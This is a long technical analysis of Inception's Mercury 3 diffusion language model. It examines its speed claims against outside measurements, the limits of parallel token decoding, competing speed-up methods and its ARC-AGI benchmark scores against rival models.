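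None of the studies establishes when diffusion would lose its speed advantage in a commercial service. Peng and colleagues used the same research library that vLLM outperformed by a factor of 20 in the Qwen test. Google DeepMind tuned DiffusionGemma for single requests and had not yet optimised it for larger batches, so its figure of 32 may rise. Hardware trends also favour diffusion, because new chips' arithmetic capacity has been growing faster than their memory bandwidth.

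In Inception's own report, Khanna and colleagues say that Mercury Coder Mini, the smaller of the company's first two models, exceeded 1,100 tokens per second "in latency-optimized regimes", meaning settings chosen to make each response quick. A provider can do this by keeping batches small, but then each chip serves fewer people. The report also describes a serving engine that batches requests as they arrive and can "automatically navigate the speed/quality trade-off under production workloads". That could mean the engine uses fewer denoising steps when it is busy. If so, answer quality might vary with the time of day, which a customer could check by repeating the same test at busy and quiet hours.

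### Long prompts and the cache

Plain masked diffusion has no exact key-value cache, so longer prompts slow it more than they slow models that have one. When Peng and colleagues lengthened the prompt from about 40 tokens to about 920, LLaMA and the block diffusion model slowed by about 10 percent. LLaDA slowed by about 75 percent when generating 64 tokens and by about half when generating 1,024.

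One remedy is to reuse slightly outdated results. Kedia and colleagues describe two methods that do this, both based on the observation that results change little from one step to the next. Fast-dLLM, which speeds up existing models, writes in blocks, keeps the results for everything outside the current block, and recomputes them all when it moves to the next. dKV-Cache stores the results for tokens it has already fixed and refreshes them from time to time. Kim and colleagues found that Fast-dLLM's method cut LLaDA's running time to between a half and a third with a 1,000-token prompt, without hurting its accuracy.

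Each refresh reprocesses the whole prompt and answer, which can delay other users. A server for autoregressive models processes a long prompt in pieces, so that people already receiving answers don't have to wait for all of it. This doesn't work when every token can draw on every other, because the server has to process the entire text in a single pass. Kedia and colleagues therefore built a scheduler that gives priority to answers in progress and saves up unused capacity until a whole refresh fits.

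DiffusionGemma avoids refreshes. It processes the prompt and the finished blocks from left to right, as an autoregressive model does, and attends in both directions only within the current block of 256 tokens. The stored results stay exact, though each finished block requires one additional pass. But the results for an early part of the prompt can't reflect what comes later. For a million-token window like Mercury 3's, this kind of design seems much more practical than repeated refreshes.

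Once a model has an exact cache, long prompts may even strengthen the case for diffusion. The chip must read the cache as well as the parameters in each pass, and with a long enough prompt the cache takes longer to read. Batching doesn't let users share that reading, because each has a different prompt. A diffusion model finalizes several tokens each time it reads the cache, so it could stay faster with more users at a time. Google DeepMind makes this argument for software agents, which accumulate long histories, but has not tested it under realistic traffic.

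### Words chosen at the same time can clash

The number of tokens filled per pass cannot rise indefinitely, because the program chooses tokens in the same pass independently of each other. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely answers to a question. A perfect network predicts "New" or "Los" for the first word with a 50 percent chance each, and "York" or "Angeles" for the second word with the same chances. If the program draws both words at once, it gets each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so half of its answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". More training would not help, because both predictions are already correct. Drawing one word and then predicting the other from it removes the error but takes two passes.

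Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, prove how small this kind of error can be. The minimum for a group of tokens filled in one pass is

C = (sum of the uncertainty of each token alone) − (uncertainty of the whole group)

where uncertainty means entropy, measured in bits. Each word in the example has one bit of uncertainty, since it amounts to a coin toss. The pair also has only one bit, because the first word determines the second. C is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It is zero when the prompt already determines every token, as in copying a list, and a good model can then fill everything in one pass. For a longer text, the minimum error is the sum over all the passes. With the best choice of groups, it never rises when the model takes an extra pass, and it reaches zero at one token per pass.

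How much the error matters depends on the task. One wrong token in a thousand hardly affects how fluent a text is. But if each token in a 1,000-token calculation has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and any error spoils the result, only about 37 percent of such calculations are correct.

*Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for each side of this contrast, using artificial languages with exactly known rules. The first result measures quality by perplexity, which rewards text that is plausible token by token. In languages where each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, masked diffusion can get close to the best possible perplexity in a number of passes that does not grow with the length of the text. The second result counts a text as wrong if it breaks the rules anywhere. It uses a language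 with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, governed by a hidden state that changes along the text, for which the number of passes has to grow in proportion to the length. Below a certain ratio of passes to tokens, more than half of the texts contain an error.

Their experiments fit both results. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, diffusion came close to the autoregressive model's perplexity in about 64 passes and ran 1.57 times as fast. Even with 2,048 passes, however, it produced more rule-breaking texts than the autoregressive model. On ordinary English, a small diffusion model matched the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium with 32 passes for 1,024 tokens and ran 2.28 times as fast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model dropped sharply when it took fewer passes than the answer had tokens.

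Feng and colleagues' theorem does not prove their conclusion that diffusion has no efficiency advantage where whole answers must be correct. Even if the number of passes must grow in proportion to the length, a model might need only one pass for every 20 tokens, and it would keep a large advantage at any length. The theorem also shows only that one difficult language exists, and English or Python may be easier. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gives a more general bound, in which doubling the number of passes halves the maximum error, and stronger dependence between tokens raises it.

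### What the error looks like in practice

Kang and colleagues designed 17 tasks to expose the problem. Ten involve a queue of customers, five involve writing short texts, and two are number puzzles. The queue tasks are easy for a person, and some differ only in whether the output tokens depend on each other.

A shuffled list of names can be in any order, but each name may appear only once. With six names, even a perfect model succeeds only 31 percent of the time if it fills two positions at a time, and 1.5 percent of the time if it fills all six at once. A perfect model could reverse the list in a single pass, because the prompt determines which name goes in each position.

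LLaDA 1.5, an improved version of LLaDA, behaved as predicted. When it wrote one token at a time, it was almost perfect at replacing a random name in the list but less than 50 percent accurate at replacing the name at a given position. As it filled more tokens per pass, accuracy fell quickly on the random task but held steady on the fixed-position task. Extra training on the tasks raised fixed-position accuracy to nearly 100 percent, even with parallel filling, but did not stop the decline on the random task. In the writing tasks, grammar worsened little when the model paraphrased a given text and most when it built a sentence from unrelated words.

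Kang and colleagues also tested an early Mercury model on lists of 5 to 20 names. It reversed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling fell sharply as the lists grew. The autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing. This is the most direct public evidence that a Mercury model has lost accuracy in this way in exchange for speed, since Inception does not reveal how many tokens its models fix per pass. Mercury 3 may do better, because it reasons before it answers. Having LLaDA 1.5 write out intermediate steps reduced the loss of accuracy in the same tests, though it took eight times as many tokens.

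Common benchmarks can miss the problem. The mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and the instruction-following benchmark IFEval covered only a narrow part of the 17 tasks' range of difficulty. A good score on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles tasks like timetabling, where the choices constrain each other and many answers are acceptable.

### Ways to reduce the error, and what they cost

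The usual safeguard is a confidence threshold. The program fixes every token whose probability exceeds a set level, such as 90 percent, or the single most probable token if none does. In the city example, each word has a probability of only 50 percent, so the program fixes one word, and the other then becomes certain. Kang and colleagues tested LLaDA 1.5 and found that a strict threshold did better than fixing the same number of tokens at every step, while a loose one caused sudden failures.

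A threshold can also fail when the model is confident about everything. Suppose the task is to replace one name, chosen at random, in a list of ten. Each name has a 90 percent chance of staying as it is. With a threshold of 80 percent, the program keeps all ten at once and replaces none. Fast-dLLM has a variant that guards against this by demanding more confidence as the number of tokens grows. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), it fixes the K most confident tokens only if

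(K + 1) × (1 − confidence of the least certain one) < γ

where γ is a number the operator sets. If γ is 0.5, for example, fixing two tokens requires a confidence above 83 percent, and fixing nine requires more than 95 percent.

DiffusionGemma's program instead accepts tokens from the most to the least certain, and stops once their total uncertainty passes a small limit. In the city example, one word's uncertainty is enough to reach the limit, so the program would not accept both words together. It then replaces the tokens it didn't accept with random ones and tries again. Because DiffusionGemma uses random-token noise, it can also change tokens it accepted earlier in the same block. Google DeepMind still reports occasional stuttering, where the model repeats a word such as "the", and attributes it to the small number of steps.

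All of these methods use more passes when the text is difficult, which reduces their speed. In the 30-billion-parameter illustration, dropping from four tokens per pass to two halves the maximum speed to 533 tokens per second. With reasoning turned on, DiffusionGemma's measured speed averaged 1,866 tokens per second on GSM8K, where a block needed about 9 passes, and 951 on competitive programming problems, where it needed about 17. An autoregressive model without such methods takes one pass per token whatever the subject.

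Training can reduce the number of passes a model needs. Google DeepMind used a final training stage that rewarded correct answers and taught its model to reach them in fewer steps. This raised the average from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20 and improved scores on two difficult benchmarks. Before that stage, the model often fell into repetitive loops when limited to 48 steps per block. Much of a commercial diffusion model's speed may therefore come from this kind of training, which outsiders can't see.

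A model's speed and benchmark score should be considered together only if the developer measured both with the same settings. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to vary and report the number of steps. A developer could measure quality with many steps and speed with few, and users would not be able to get both results at once.

### Other ways to speed up a language model

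Speculative decoding also produces several tokens per pass, but keeps the autoregressive model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, supplies the next token itself, and the cycle starts again. The average time per token, in the notation of *DFlash* (2026), is

L = (T_draft + T_verify) ÷ τ

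where τ is the average number of tokens gained per cycle. If the 30-billion-parameter model takes 3.75 milliseconds to check a draft, the small model takes 1 millisecond to write it, and each cycle yields four tokens, the result is about 842 tokens per second. That is most of the way to the diffusion model's 1,067.

Speculative decoding is attractive because it need not change the output. *XPress* (2026) explains that the standard rule for accepting drafts preserves the large model's probabilities exactly, so users get the same quality sooner. Diffusion doesn't guarantee this. But an operator can also accept drafts more leniently, which *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) treats as a second way to trade quality for speed.

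Multi-token prediction is a similar method in which the model itself, or a small module attached to it, drafts the next few tokens. In Google DeepMind's test, it raised Gemma 4's speed from 204 to 303 tokens per second, which reduced DiffusionGemma's speed advantage from 7.1 times to 4.8 times. A better drafter might reduce it further. According to the same report, the best speculative methods yield three to six tokens per pass. Even three could have brought Gemma 4 to about 600 tokens per second if checking the drafts took no extra time.

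Baseten, which hosts Mercury for Inception, argues that such methods ease the bottleneck without removing it. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but drafting does have a practical limit. When a token is rejected, all the drafted tokens after it are discarded too, and later tokens in a draft are more likely to be rejected. DiffusionGemma's 20 tokens per pass is well beyond what drafting has achieved.

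The two approaches are also merging. *DFlash* and *XPress* both use a small diffusion model as the drafter, since it can fill a whole draft in one pass, and the large autoregressive model then rejects words that don't fit together. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) uses a single model for both steps, drafting by diffusion and then checking the draft autoregressively. Nvidia's researchers found this to be the most effective way to use their model's parallel predictions, and they describe getting the full possible speed from diffusion alone as an open problem.

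The third route is to change the chip. Cerebras and Groq make processors that keep a model's parameters in memory on the chip, which is much faster to read than a GPU's separate memory. This directly reduces the memory bottleneck without changing the model's output. However, the on-chip memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over many chips or a very large one, and customers need access to specialised hardware. Khanna and colleagues say that only custom chips had reached 1,000 tokens per second before Mercury did so on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. A diffusion model could run on specialised chips too, but would probably gain less from them, because much of the time it saves is time spent reading memory.

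## How fast is Mercury 3 in use?

Inception says Mercury 3 outputs 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia GPUs and runs four to eight times faster than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Hiner reports the same speed advantage over GLM-5.3 Flash. Inception does not state how long the test prompts were, how much reasoning the models did, how many requests each GPU was handling, or whether the timing included the wait for the first token. Each of these can change the result a good deal.

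### What the claim implies about the rivals

The three rivals should all run at roughly 134 to 267 tokens per second (1,068 divided by eight and by four). The available outside timings fit this range fairly well.

In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG code. At the highest effort setting, Haiku generated 67,647 tokens in 5 minutes and 9 seconds, or 219 per second. At low effort, it took 7 seconds and cost 0.0936 cents, which at Haiku's prices means about 1,870 tokens, or 267 per second. Mercury 3's stated speed is 4.9 times Haiku's speed at the highest effort and 4.0 times its speed at low effort.

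The best guide to GPT-6 Luna's speed is its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs at 126 tokens per second at its highest effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*. Mercury 3's 1,068 would be 8.5 times as fast. If the newer Luna runs at a similar speed to the older one, that accounts for the upper end of Inception's range. Inception's implied speeds for its rivals look reasonable, although there is no comparable outside figure for GLM-5.3 Flash. The claim depends mostly on whether customers get anything close to 1,068 tokens per second from Mercury 3.

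Tokens per second is also an imperfect unit, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the same text takes about 30 percent more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5. Willison found 25 percent on one long prompt. If a Mercury token holds as much text as a Haiku 4.5 token did, Mercury 3 produced words about six times as fast as Haiku 5.5 did in its longer run.

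### What outside testers have measured

Artificial Analysis had published no speed for Mercury 3 by early December. Its overview of the company's models, *Inception*, covered only Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5. OpenRouter and Vercel both offer Mercury 3 and publish live speeds for their models. For now, the best evidence is how fast earlier Mercury models ran compared with Inception's figures for them.

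In 2025 Artificial Analysis timed Inception's two original coding models on Nvidia H100 chips, using coding prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Mercury Coder Mini reached 1,109 tokens per second and the larger Mercury Coder Small reached 737.

Inception announced Mercury 2 with a speed of 1,009 tokens per second. In March 2026, AI := Driven (2026), a site that tracks AI releases, quoted an Artificial Analysis measurement of about 655. By July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 at 939, more than twice the speed of the next fastest model. In June, Design for Online's *Inception*, a page of live statistics for the OpenRouter version of the model, showed a much lower speed of 141.

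Reported speeds for Mercury 2.5 vary just as widely. Inception announced it at 1,107 tokens per second, and Artificial Analysis measured 770 in September. OpenRouter's *Inception* (2026) listed a median of 205 in October, close to the 222 that OpenRouter showed on launch day.

| Model | Announced speed (tokens per second) | Date of reading | Source of reading | Measured speed (tokens per second) |
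|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | over 1,000 | 2025 | Artificial Analysis | 1,109 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | March 2026 | Artificial Analysis, quoted by AI := Driven | about 655 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | June 2026 | Design for Online | 141 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 939 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | 8 September 2026 | OpenRouter | 222 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 770 |
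| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | October 2026 | OpenRouter | 205 |

In the table, Artificial Analysis's readings for Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5 are 65 to 93 percent of the announced speeds, and the OpenRouter readings are 14 to 20 percent. Artificial Analysis also once measured Mercury 2 at 1,196 tokens per second, well above the announced 1,009. If Mercury 3 fell short of its announced speed by the same proportions as Mercury 2.5, Artificial Analysis would have measured about 740 tokens per second with its September method, and the OpenRouter reading would be about 200.

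The size of Mercury's lead also depends on the tester. In September, Inception's home page, *When Every Millisecond Matters*, advertised five to seven times the throughput of "speed optimized frontier models". Artificial Analysis's figures support that claim. The 770 tokens per second it measured for Mercury is about six times the 126 it measured for GPT-5.6 Luna, and seven times the median of 109 for models in Mercury 2.5's price range. But OpenRouter showed GPT-5.6 Luna at 60 to 169 tokens per second in August, depending on which company's servers ran it, which makes Mercury 2.5's 205 only 1.2 to 3.4 times as fast. This comparison is rough because OpenRouter's customers may send different kinds of requests to the two models, but it is closer to what a developer using OpenRouter would have seen.

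### How testers define speed

Testers use four main measures:

- Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet's main standards body, counts the time spent on the network, on checking the user's account, in a queue and on processing the prompt.
- Time to first answer token also includes any reasoning the model does before it starts its answer.
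- End-to-end time runs until the last token arrives.
- Output speed, in tokens per second, has at least two formulas.

Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis started the clock for output speed when the first chunk of text arrived. The formula, which survives in an older copy of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, is

output speed = (all tokens − tokens in the first chunk) ÷ (time of last chunk − time of first chunk)

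On 3 November it switched to a simpler one, as Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains:

output speed = all tokens ÷ time from sending the request to receiving the last token

The new formula includes the initial wait, which lowers every model's result. Fast models' results fall the most, because the wait is a larger share of their total time.

The old formula subtracts the first chunk, which matters for diffusion models because they may deliver text in blocks. Suppose a model sends 512 tokens in two blocks of 256, the first after 1 second and the second 0.24 seconds later. The old formula divides 256 tokens by 0.24 seconds and gives 1,067 tokens per second. Without subtracting the first block, the result would be 2,133. The new formula divides 512 by 1.24 and gives 413. If the answer fitted in a single block, the old formula would give no result,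 because no time passes between the first chunk and the last. Inception has not disclosed how its servers send text, so it is unclear how much this affects Mercury.

OpenRouter describes its throughput figure as "how fast the model writes", and Vercel's *AI Gateway Provider Latency and Throughput Metrics* describes throughput as the rate at which a provider returns output tokens. It is unclear from either description whether the initial wait is included. If it is, that could explain much of the gap. A model that writes 1,107 tokens per second after a one-second wait takes 1.23 seconds to produce a 250-token answer. Over the whole request, that is 204 tokens per second, almost exactly OpenRouter's October figure. This is only a possible explanation, since OpenRouter does not give the typical answer length.

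Artificial Analysis changed several other parts of its method in November. It used to count every model's output with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and now uses each provider's own count. The headline speed used to be the median for prompts of 10,000 tokens, and is now an average over prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and over tasks in which an agent calls the model repeatedly. A request that fails through the provider's fault counts as a speed of zero. Any speed Artificial Analysis publishes for Mercury 3 will follow these rules, so it will probably be well below 1,068 even if Inception's measurement was accurate.

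### Hardware, load and prompts

Inception's figures probably come from favourable conditions, while outside testers time the service that customers use. The current version of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* says its results are not meant to show a given piece of hardware's maximum performance.

The same chips can produce very different speeds. The developers of the vLLM serving engine report raising a model's speed from 125 to 262 tokens per second on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. They used multi-token prediction and processed prompts on separate chips from the ones that generate the output. The phrase "on NVIDIA GPUs" in Inception's announcement is therefore consistent with a wide range of speeds, and would be even if we knew which GPUs Inception used.

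Large batches slow each user down, so a company could get a higher measured speed by running a tester's requests on a nearly empty machine. Artificial Analysis prohibits this and checks for it by sending identical requests from ordinary accounts that the provider cannot easily recognise.

Load is probably not the main reason for Mercury 2.5's low speed on OpenRouter, though. Throughput was already about 220 tokens per second on launch day, when the busiest application there had put only 13.9 million tokens through the model. By October, the busiest application had put through 13.1 billion tokens and median latency had doubled from 1.03 to 2.05 seconds, but throughput had fallen by only 8 percent. The cause is more likely the kind of requests OpenRouter's customers send or the way OpenRouter calculates speed. The busiest application at both times was Hermes Agent, an open-source agent, and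 agents often send a long history and get back a short instruction.

Longer prompts also lower the speed, and Artificial Analysis raised its default prompt from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens on 2 March 2026. This may be one reason Mercury Coder Mini scored 1,109 and Mercury 2.5 only 770. It does not explain why Mercury 2 reached 939 when tested with the longer prompts in July.

Difficult passages take more denoising steps, so raising the reasoning effort can change the speed as well as the number of tokens. A single speed figure like 1,068 therefore can't apply to every setting.

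Failed requests also add delay, because the user must resend them. Artificial Analysis recorded failures in 1.5 percent of its requests to Mercury 2.5 and in none of those to Mercury 2. Mercury 2.5's availability on OpenRouter was 96.9 percent over three days in October, counting errors and empty responses as failures.

### How long the first token takes

Output speed doesn't include the wait for the first token, and outside figures for that wait are less favourable to Inception. Its home page promised a first token in under 300 milliseconds. In live traffic, Vercel shows a median wait of 1.4 seconds for Mercury 2.5 and 0.4 seconds for Mercury 2. Design for Online put Mercury 2's wait at 321 milliseconds in June.

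Artificial Analysis found the opposite order, with Mercury 2.5 taking 2.09 seconds to produce the first token of its answer and Mercury 2 taking 3.66. Artificial Analysis sends both models the same prompts, whereas Vercel's customers choose what to send to each. Mercury 2.5 may also do less reasoning before it answers.

Mercury models do well against their rivals on this measure. Artificial Analysis gives a median of 9.20 seconds for models in Mercury 2's price range, about two and a half times as long as Mercury 2 takes. It lists Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning at 15.11 seconds on Google Vertex, the model's quickest provider by this measure. Inception's claim is about Haiku 5.5, which is a year newer, so the gap with that model may be smaller.

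### When output speed decides the wait

A simple formula shows how the two kinds of delay combine:

end-to-end time ≈ time to first token + number of tokens ÷ output speed

The table applies it to outputs of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, and 2,000 tokens. The output speeds are Inception's figure for Mercury 3, Artificial Analysis's September measurement for Mercury 2.5 and Willison's slower timing for Haiku 5.5. The times to first token are made up for illustration.

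| Output speed (tokens per second) | Time to first token | 100 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,068 | 1.0 s | 1.1 s | 2.9 s |
| 770 | 1.0 s | 1.1 s | 3.6 s |
| 219 | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |
| 219 | 0.4 s | 0.9 s | 9.5 s |

With the same one-second wait, a model running at 1,068 tokens per second finishes the short output only 0.4 seconds sooner than one running at 219, but it finishes the long one more than seven seconds sooner. Running at 770 tokens per second instead of 1,068 would add almost no time to the short output and less than a second to the long one.

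The last row shows that a slower model can finish short outputs first if it starts sooner. With a 0.6-second head start, the model that generates 219 tokens per second stays ahead until the output reaches about 165 tokens. With a one-second head start, which is the difference between Vercel's readings for Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5, it would stay ahead until about 275 tokens.

As a rule of thumb, output speed matters more than the wait for the first token when the output has more tokens than the model could generate during that wait. If the wait is one second, the threshold is 219 tokens for the slower model and 1,068 for Mercury 3. Increasing Mercury 3's output speed would therefore do little for most short replies, and shortening the wait would help more.

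Reasoning can make the output long even when the answer is short. If a model waits one second and then generates 1,900 reasoning tokens, the first word of its answer appears after 2.8 seconds at 1,068 tokens per second and after 9.7 seconds at 219. These times are not far from Artificial Analysis's measurements of 2.09 seconds for Mercury 2.5 and 9.20 seconds for the median model in Mercury 2's price range. Ermon's description of Mercury 3's answers as "almost instant" fits a short reply with little reasoning better than a reply with this much.

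The example also shows how strongly Artificial Analysis's new formula depends on output length. Over the whole request, the model in the top row produces 91 tokens per second when it writes 100 tokens and 696 when it writes 2,000. By this measure, it is 1.3 times as fast as the model in the third row for the short output and 3.5 times as fast for the long one, although it writes 4.9 times as fast in both cases.

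A model that needs fewer tokens for the same task also finishes sooner. Mercury 2.5 generated 35 million tokens on the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against a median of 85 million for comparable models. At 770 tokens per second, handling one request at a time, this would take about 13 hours. A model with the median token count and the median speed of 109 tokens per second would take about 217 hours. Mercury 2.5 would therefore finish these tests about 17 times as fast, although its output speed is only about 7 times the median. Some of the token savings could come from stopping early on hard tasks.

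### The 16 percent gain from agents

Inception credits its swarms of Mercury 3 agents with a 16 percent gain in speed. If the published 1,068 tokens per second includes that gain, the speed without it would have been about 920 tokens per second.

A gain of this size is useful but ordinary in this kind of engineering. vLLM reports that one rewritten routine for DeepSeek V3.2, a large Chinese model, made it 6 percent faster, and that another cut the time per token by up to 17 percent on long texts. OpenAI had also already used a model in this way. In July 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped optimise its own forward pass by finding work that the system could prepare in advance, skip or run in parallel. Willison (2026) notes in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* that OpenAI credited this work with helping it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent.

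Speed is a good target for agents because they can measure it automatically. An agent can change some code, time the result, check that the output is still correct and keep the change if it helps. Inception's result suggests that Mercury 3 can usefully do some of this work. Inception has not disclosed how many agents it ran or for how long, what they changed, or how much its staff guided them. It also has not reported whether answer quality stayed the same, which matters because taking fewer denoising steps makes a diffusion model faster but can make its answers worse.

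Hiner calls this work recursive self-improvement, which means that an AI system improves itself and the improved system is then better at making further improvements. A faster model helps a little with the next round. If the agents spent all their time waiting for the model, a 16 percent gain in speed would cut a week's work to six days. But the agents would only have the same ideas sooner, and the easiest savings would already be gone. Speed would double in five rounds if each round gained 16 percent, but if each gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would level off at about 36 percent.

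OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* claims that the loop in which its models help make later ones more efficient is tightening, because better models can do more of this work independently. Inception has reported only one round for Mercury 3, so we can't tell whether its gains would shrink or continue. A stronger test would give successive Mercury models the same starting code and computing time, then check whether the later ones find larger savings without lowering the benchmark scores.

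## Is it as capable as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5?

According to Hiner, Inception claims that Mercury 3 beats Luna, Haiku and GLM-5.3 Flash on agentic benchmarks, which test tasks that take many steps, such as finding something on a website. Constantin describes a lead over the same three models across a broader range of tests. Inception published its launch benchmark scores as an image, and the text of its announcement doesn't include individual scores or state how much reasoning effort each model used.

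Inception's descriptions of Mercury 3, "outperforms" and "on par or better", would both be accurate if it tied with Luna and Haiku on some benchmarks and beat them on the rest. A buyer would want to know which benchmarks it tied on, since a lead in web browsing is little use to someone who needs a model for spreadsheets.

### Mercury 3 on ARC Prize's puzzles

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles, includes a model called Mercury 3 Preview in its *Results* table. The foundation has three tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other in every pair, then apply it to a new grid. People with no training can solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games that the model has to learn by playing. ARC Prize tests commercial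 models on tasks it keeps private, so developers can't simply train on the answers.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5 | 61.8 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.0 | 65.8 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.7 | 59.6 | — |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5 | 89.2 | 35.00 |

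Mercury 3 and Haiku 5.5 are level on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. They are half a point apart, which is less than one task out of about 120 hidden tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash is four points ahead of Mercury 3, or about five tasks, which could also be chance. These scores fit Ermon's word "comparable" better than "outperforms".

GPT-6 Luna has no separate score. ARC Prize lists the whole GPT-6 family in one row, with 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2, presumably the result of the strongest member. The previous Luna was two points ahead of Mercury 3 on the first test and two behind on the second, so a modest improvement would put the new Luna ahead on both.

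DeepSeek's and Google's fast models did clearly better than Mercury 3, but neither is among the three rivals Hiner and Constantin name. Haiku and Luna are well-known, sensible reference points, but matching them doesn't necessarily put a model near the top of its class.

The grid puzzles may also suit a diffusion model unusually well. The examples determine every cell of the one correct answer, so filling in many tokens at once should do little harm. Kang and colleagues saw an early Mercury model fail on a kind of task that has many acceptable answers, which these puzzles don't test.

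### The low score on interactive games

Mercury 3's 0.17 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is the lowest score that ARC Prize lists for that test between June and November 2026. Haiku's 2.82 percent is about 17 times higher, though both models failed almost completely. The test's games are the closest to an agentic test in these results, because the model has to act, observe what happens and adjust. Mercury 3's lower score doesn't support Inception's claim of a lead on agentic benchmarks, but it doesn't refute the claim either, because booking a flight and working out an unexplained game call for different skills, and scores this close to zero are a poor way to rank two models.

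Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of changing two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories to make them fit. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's version.

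ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two kinds of harness. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The results table doesn't show which one Mercury 3 used. A better harness might raise its score, but probably not to the level of the strongest models. Even with the standard harness and low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent, about a hundred times Mercury 3's score.

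It is unclear what "Preview" means in the model's name. ARC Prize warns that results marked "preview" are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing. But Inception has also used the word in product names, such as the "Mercury 2.5 Preview" listed on OpenRouter. The tested model may therefore have been an early version of Mercury 3, and the released version could score differently.

### Why the effort setting matters

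A reasoning model's score depends on how much reasoning it does before it answers. In Willison's drawing test, Haiku 5.5 generated about 36 times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at low effort. A comparison with Haiku 5.5 therefore means little unless the tester states the effort setting.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much one model's score can vary:

| Effort | Score with standard harness (%) | Score with reasoning preserved (%) |
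|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the standard harness, Astra scored more than three times as much at maximum effort as at low effort. With its reasoning preserved, the setting hardly mattered. More effort did not always cost more, either: the standard run cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at maximum. (It is odd that no effort beat low effort, and one run at each setting is not enough to explain why.)

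Inception has compared its models with a rival at low effort before. Its September product description on OpenRouter likens Mercury 2.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting. The setting makes a big difference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 59.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 10.3 percent, so the two would hardly belong in the same group if Luna ran at full effort. Inception was right to name the setting in September, but the text of the Mercury 3 announcement mentions "GPT-6 Luna" and "Claude Haiku 5.5" without giving a setting.

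A comparison with a rival at low effort can still be fair, because a faster model can generate more tokens in the same time. In ten seconds, a model that generates 1,068 tokens per second can produce 10,680 tokens of reasoning and answer, while one that generates 219 can produce 2,190. For someone who can wait only ten seconds, the relevant comparison is therefore Mercury 3 at fairly high effort against Haiku at a lower one. Inception's claim might hold in that comparison but fail when each model runs at maximum effort, which is the relevant comparison for someone who wants the best possible answer and doesn't mind the wait.

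### How the rivals score on harder work

Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* reports scores on programming tasks. Haiku 5.5 scored 20.7 at maximum effort (uncertainty interval 8.0 to 33.3), and GPT-6 Luna scored 10.7 at its default setting (4.0 to 17.3). Each model worked inside its own company's coding program. The intervals overlap, and much of Haiku's apparent lead may come from its extra effort.

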